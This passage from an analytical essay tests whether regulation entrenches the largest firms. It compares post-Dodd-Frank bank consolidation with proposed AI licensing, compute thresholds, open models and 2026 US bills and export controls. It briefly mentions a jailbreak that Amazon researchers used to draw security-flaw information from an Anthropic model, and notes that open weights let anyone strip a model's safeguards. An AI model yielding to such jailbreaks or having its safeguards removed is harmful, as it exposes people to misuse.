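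This result is the closest any of these studies comes to Andreessen's claim, and it does not depend on fixed costs, since a capital requirement grows with the bank. A simulation can isolate cause in a way that historical data cannot, but its results hold only as far as the model resembles the industry. The extra concentration also made a banking crisis less likely in the model, so Corbae and D'Erasmo treat it as part of a trade-off. The 8.5 per cent figure comes from Basel III, an international agreement that countries without a Dodd-Frank Act also adopted.

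### Why new banks stopped opening

Entry matters most to Andreessen's argument, because the cartel he describes depends on keeping newcomers out. Almost no new banks opened after the crisis. McCord and Prescott, economists at the Richmond Fed, found that banks left the industry at about the same rate in 2008–13 as in 2002–07, so most of the drop in numbers came from the lack of new banks. According to Baily and Montalbano's summary, they calculated that there would have been 10.7 per cent more banks in the smallest class if entry had continued at its old pace. They found some signs that regulation was a cause, including slower and harder approval for new banks, but did not consider the evidence conclusive. Baily and Montalbano thought weak demand for banking after the recession was a more likely cause.

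The Act cannot have caused the collapse in the number of new small banks, though it may have kept that number low afterwards. By the Council's count, the number of new banks with under $100 million in assets fell by 98 per cent between 2006 and 2010, and President Obama did not sign the law until July 2010.

Adams and Gramlich, in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016), estimated that at least three-quarters of the fall in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation. They blamed low interest rates and a weak economy. Low rates hurt new banks more because all their loans carry current rates, while established banks still earn higher rates on older loans. They also noticed that existing banks had stopped opening branches in new markets at the same time. If regulatory costs for new banks had been the obstacle, branch openings should have held up better, because an existing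 bank already has a charter and a compliance department.

Adams and Gramlich allowed that regulation might become a separate obstacle once interest rates rose. Rates rose to more than 5 per cent in 2023, and the number of new banks stayed below twenty a year, compared with about a hundred a year before the crisis. This supports the regulatory explanation but does not prove it. Several regional banks failed that spring, which may have discouraged people from opening new ones, and online lenders had taken some of the business that a new bank might once have sought.

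### The rules that penalise size

The Act has many exemptions for banks with less than $10 billion in assets. *Too Small to Succeed* (Kaufman 2017), a law student's review of the main rules, concluded that the exemptions and tailoring left community banks with no significant extra burden compared with large banks. That may understate the burden, since a small bank still has to pay someone to find out which rules apply to it, but the exemptions do remove much of the fixed cost that would give large banks an advantage.

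The Federal Reserve makes the largest banks hold extra capital, in amounts that rise with their size and their ties to other firms. When it adopted this surcharge in 2015, it expected the extra capital to range from 1 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The surcharge gives a large bank a reason to stay smaller, or at least simpler.

The Act also forbids a financial firm from buying another if the combined company would hold more than 10 per cent of the liabilities of all American financial firms. The limit applies only to acquisitions, so a bank can still pass 10 per cent by attracting customers. The break-up plan that the Senate rejected in 2010 would not have allowed that. The 1994 branching law has a similar cap on deposits, with an exception for buying failed banks. JPMorgan Chase was already over that cap when it bought the failed First Republic Bank in May 2023, a month before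 Andreessen's essay. The exception lets the largest banks grow in a crisis, when the government most needs buyers for failed banks.

The firmest limit on any of the four banks was a penalty for misconduct, not one of the Dodd-Frank Act's size rules. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, just under $2 trillion in assets. It lifted the cap in June 2025. Between 2017 and 2022, Wells Fargo shrank slightly while JPMorgan Chase grew from $2.5 trillion to $3.7 trillion. Regulators can evidently stop a giant bank from growing when they choose to, but this cap applied only to Wells Fargo and left its rivals free to take the business.

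### Do investors still expect a rescue?

A bank can be entrenched without growing. If lenders expect the government to rescue it, they charge it lower interest rates, a subsidy its smaller rivals do not get.

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu tested whether the subsidy had shrunk. They compared what investors charged to bear the credit risk of the largest American banks before and after Lehman Brothers failed, adjusting for how close each bank was to insolvency. At the same level of risk, the banks paid much more to borrow after Lehman's failure. Berndt and her colleagues inferred that creditors had come to see a rescue as much less likely and expected to bear more of the losses themselves.

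If the study is right, the largest banks lost part of their most valuable advantage in the years when Andreessen says they were consolidating it. It is less clear how much of that loss the Act caused. The study compares the periods before and after Lehman's failure in 2008, and watching the government let a giant firm collapse could have made creditors expect fewer rescues without any new law. The study also infers the probability of a rescue from prices, so its estimate depends on how well its model measures a bank's risk.

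During the panic of March 2023, the government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, even those with balances far above the insured limit, but let the banks' shareholders and bondholders take losses. In the following weeks, many customers moved their money from regional banks to the largest ones. Bondholders may have stopped counting on a rescue, but large depositors still seem to have believed that the biggest banks were the safest.

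### After the rules loosened

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which the Act's stricter supervision applies automatically from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. If regulation were the main thing protecting the largest banks, loosening it should have brought in challengers. The most visible result was instead a merger between BB&T and SunTrust, two regional banks with more than $200 billion in assets each. They agreed to combine in February 2019, in what was then the largest American bank deal since the financial crisis.

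Federal regulators loosened the rules again in 2025 by withdrawing the tougher merger policies they had adopted the year before. Capital One merged with Discover that year, and PNC agreed to buy the Colorado lender FirstBank, according to WTOP's *20 Biggest Banks in America* (2026). S&P Global's *50 largest US banks by total assets, Q4 2025* (2026) reports that the Spanish bank Santander announced a $12.23 billion purchase of Webster Financial in February 2026, the third-biggest US bank deal since 2010. The banks had other reasons to merge, including the cost of technology, so looser rules may not have caused these deals, but consolidation continued after the rules loosened, as it did after 1994. The deals also created larger rivals for the top four banks, though Capital One, at $672 billion in assets, is still about a sixth the size of JPMorgan Chase's main bank.

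New charters have been slower to respond. Erebor Bank opened in 2026 with backing from technology investors and had $4.7 billion in assets by the middle of the year, according to EconoMonitor's *Erebor Bank* (2026). It was still losing money then. Few groups of local business owners could start a bank on that scale, so Erebor is poor evidence that people can again start the kind of small banks that used to open every year.

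## Would AI licensing protect the largest labs?

American banks needed a charter long before the Dodd-Frank Act added to their rules in 2010. In 2023, anyone could train and release an AI model without the government's permission. A first licence would therefore change more for AI companies than the Act changed for banks, and the history of bank charters may be a better guide to its effects than the Act. A 1935 law required federal regulators to consider whether a community needed another bank before they insured its deposits. Sam Peltzman, one of the economists Yandle built on, estimated in 1965 that federal control of entry had substantially reduced the number of new banks. The AI proposals of 2023 would have required safety tests, not evidence that the market needed another lab, but an agency with wide discretion could start to consider market need as well.

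Licensing would protect the largest labs only if licences were expensive or slow enough to obtain that they deterred newcomers. Potential competitors would also have to need one, because a licence required only of the leading labs would not shield them from competition. The cartel Andreessen warns of would also require an agency that depends on the established labs for knowledge or staff. A more independent agency might shut out newcomers by accident, but it could correct the mistake.

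### What supporters of licensing concede

Some of the best support for Andreessen's argument comes from people who take licensing seriously. A month after his essay, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, discussed requiring one licence to deploy a highly capable model and possibly another to develop it. A company would get the deployment licence by showing that it met a set of safety standards. For the development licence, it might have to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before training began. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the most dangerous work, and they thought licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden.

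"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, warns that licensing could centralise power in the companies allowed to build the most capable systems. It also expects a continuing risk of regulatory capture, since much of the expertise an agency needs sits inside those companies. Its proposed remedies include waiting periods before officials can take industry jobs, independent experts, and subsidies for smaller developers. Seven of the paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. A suspicious reader could see them as what Andreessen calls "bootleggers", people who support regulation because they profit from it, but the paper openly describes how licensing could favour large labs.

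In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Mark Zuckerberg conceded that a company like Facebook "inherently just has the resources" to follow more rules, and that a smaller company starting out might find it harder. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quoted his remarks.

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, predicts that licensing would raise an "insurmountable market-entry barrier" for many newcomers and entrench the established firms. He considers a licence that would require chatbot providers to prove that their products were sufficiently fair and accurate before they entered the market. The same requirement would apply to a two-person start-up and to Google. Zhang does not estimate the cost, and his argument is much weaker against a licence that applies only to the most capable models.

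In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) opposes a central regulator but is less worried about the labs capturing it. He accepts that regulated firms often shape their rules but says technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He is more worried about lawyers, the healthcare industry, schools and media companies, who could press a single agency to slow a technology that threatens their income. They might, for example, ask it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. In that case, the labs' opponents would capture the agency, and licensing would not create an AI cartel.

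Ball proposes letting the government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers that volunteer for it. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Competition between certifiers might make capture harder, but the legal protection would most benefit companies that could afford to get certified.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rely on general laws against fraud and negligence. He argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to favour a few well-organised companies, while the cost is spread too thinly across the public for anyone to lobby against them. Lawsuits also favour firms that can pay for lawyers, so his approach would remove one route to regulatory capture, but large firms would still have an advantage.

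An agency's budget will partly determine how much it depends on the labs. Ball points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls on AI chips. It had bipartisan support but too little money and outdated computer systems. He also grants that the American and British AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff. An agency that can test models itself has less need to rely on the results a lab reports.

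### Open models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) loses most of that control. Ball notes that such developers often cannot monitor how their models are used, and that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power.

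Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly if it turns out to be dangerous, and suggest not releasing a model openly until it appears sufficiently safe. A licence that required the power to withdraw a model would effectively ban open release for every model it covered, because developers cannot recall a model once others have copies. A subsidy would not help them meet that requirement.

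Andreessen's prediction is most convincing here. Free models limit what the closed labs can charge, and a licensing requirement could remove the most capable ones from the market even if nobody intended to protect the labs. Banning them might still be justified if they could help someone make a pathogen, because nobody could recall them after publication. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but he acknowledged that this could change with the next generation.

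An American licence also would not stop a Chinese company such as DeepSeek from publishing weights that Americans could download. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to whichever models people in a country may use, but this would be easier to enforce against a company selling a service than against a file that anyone can copy. American developers of open models would be the most likely to lose out, and the closed labs would still have foreign competition.

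### Where the threshold sits

The usual answer to Andreessen is to exempt developers below a threshold of computing power or revenue. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can work out in advance whether it will cross that threshold, and if it can afford that much computing, it can probably afford compliance too.

Ball objects that as the frontier advances, a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover smaller firms. He expects any given capability to cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year. Suppose an agency requires a licence for capabilities that cost $100 million to train. At that rate, a newcomer could reach them for $10 million a year later and for $1 million the year after that. Unless the agency changed its rule, the newcomer would still need a licence.

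A threshold set in arithmetic operations would reach smaller firms more slowly, since they would cross it only as computing got cheaper. But better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models without crossing it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a formula that would lower the threshold as algorithms improve, which would keep dangerous models covered but also bring smaller developers under the rule. Regulators would therefore have a safety reason to lower the threshold even if no lab lobbied for it.

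A revenue test like the one in California's SB 53 protects small firms better, but it could miss a well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and no sales. Legislators can also raise a threshold, as Congress did for banks in 2018. The exemption is a good answer to Andreessen as long as it stays in place, and its terms will matter more than whether a licence is required.

### Training costs and compliance costs

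Training a frontier model is so expensive that the price of a licence might hardly matter. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent about $40 million on hardware and energy to train GPT-4. They found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

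No comparable figure exists for a frontier licence, and the nearest published estimates concern other rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality-management system required for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The upper set-up figure is about 1 per cent of the estimated cost of training GPT-4. Testing models for weapons-related abilities and protecting them against theft would cost more, but even a licence costing ten times the upper set-up figure would add only about a tenth to the cost of training.

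Licensing would burden firms that compete on small budgets the most, provided the rule covered them. DeepSeek reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. The European set-up figure would be about 7 per cent of that, and a licence ten times as expensive would be 70 per cent.

Waiting for a license could cost a start-up more than the paperwork. A start-up with monthly salary and computing costs of $3 million would spend $18 million during a six-month review, before it had anything to sell. An established lab could keep selling its previous model while it waited. A deadline for the agency's decision would help small developers more than a lower fee would.

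### Concentration without a licence

A few companies came to lead AI without any licence to protect them. Vipra and Korinek explain why in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). A lab pays for training once, and serving each extra customer costs relatively little, so its average cost falls as it gains customers. If training costs $1 billion, a lab with 100 million users has to recover $10 from each, while a rival with 5 million has to recover $200. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve the whole market at a lower cost than several could. They expect intense competition among less capable models.

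Korinek also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. He and Vipra treat concentration as a reason to regulate, because in a concentrated market the leading labs face less pressure from competitors. They want safety and quality standards, and antitrust enforcement to stop a dominant lab from taking over the markets for products built on its model.

This undermines the idea that large AI companies exist because of regulation, but a licence could still do harm. Where only a few firms can afford to challenge the leaders, losing one challenger matters more. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and spent billions of dollars catching up, so a licence would probably not have stopped him. A smaller firm with a cheaper method would have been more vulnerable. Falling training costs can also erase an advantage based on those costs, but a licensing requirement would remain until it was repealed.

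Andreessen's mechanism would therefore affect a fairly narrow group of developers, those that could afford to train a model above the threshold but could not afford or otherwise meet the licence conditions. If the threshold were high and licensing decisions were quick, the group might include almost no one except open developers. It would grow if the threshold fell or reviews took longer.

### Proposals in 2026

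Several of the measures debated in 2026 would restrict AI models without licensing them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most drastic proposal in September, amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would ban anyone from developing it, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

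A ban that applies to everyone gives no company a protected market. The pause is harder to judge, because it would stop challengers from catching up if the leading labs could keep selling their existing models while it lasted. The summary lists no exemption for small developers, though a pause limited to advanced AI would not affect many of them.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a milder bill. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models, and Reuters said the American companies with such models were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

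The proposal would give the government a veto rather than require a licence, because a release would be legal unless the government objected. The veto would work much like a licence if companies had to wait for the government to finish testing. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, which would make the government less dependent on the labs' own results. A bill limited to the three leading labs would burden them first, but it would apply to a challenger as soon as the challenger caught up.

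Others have proposed mandatory safety audits by outside experts. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter, calls these audits a "textbook regulatory moat" because of their fixed costs. That objection is much weaker if small teams are exempt.

| Measure | Requirement | Who is covered | Is it a licence? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence; pause on other advanced development until an agency can review models | Any person or company; no size exemption in the sponsors' summary | The ban is not; the later review could be | Proposed in September 2026 |
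| Senate draft | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks; government may block a release | The most advanced models | No, unless release must wait for approval | Under negotiation in mid-September 2026, with no published text |
| Mandatory audits | Safety audits by outside experts | AI developers | No, unless a developer must pass before release | Proposal |
| Export controls on Anthropic | No access for foreign nationals | Two named models | In effect, for foreign users | Imposed in June 2026; Commerce Department agreed to lift them by 1 July |

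### The export controls of June 2026

The Trump administration restricted AI models before Congress had passed any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Masnick (2026) in Techdirt. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone because it could not tell which of its customers were foreign nationals.

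The government acted after Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used it to get information about some security flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) report in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department had agreed by 1 July to lift the controls.

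Other large labs besides Anthropic were affected. Later that month, Masnick (2026) wrote that the administration had also made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, and that officials were reportedly furious that Meta would not let them vet its models. In Reason, Nick Gillespie called the new regulation self-serving but expected consumers to lose out, and he acknowledged that Anthropic and OpenAI might not like the controls.

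These restrictions did not favour the leading labs as a group. They took two of Anthropic's best models off the market for more than two weeks, which if anything helped its competitors. Masnick accuses Anthropic of having wanted a "regulatory moat", since Amodei had published a plan for federal regulation days earlier, but the restrictions did not give it one.

The same powers could still be harder on a small company. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) described a process of export-control threats, licensing requirements and negotiations with agencies that sometimes disagreed with each other, and predicted that other labs would face it too. Anthropic had other models to sell and staff to negotiate. A start-up with one product might not have survived until July, and a developer that had already published its weights could not have stopped foreigners from using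 them.

In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, critics of the administration's plans worry instead that officials would use licensing to refuse models they considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies. A lab could then keep its place by pleasing the government. That might produce the small circle of approved vendors that Andreessen predicted, but the government would choose its members.
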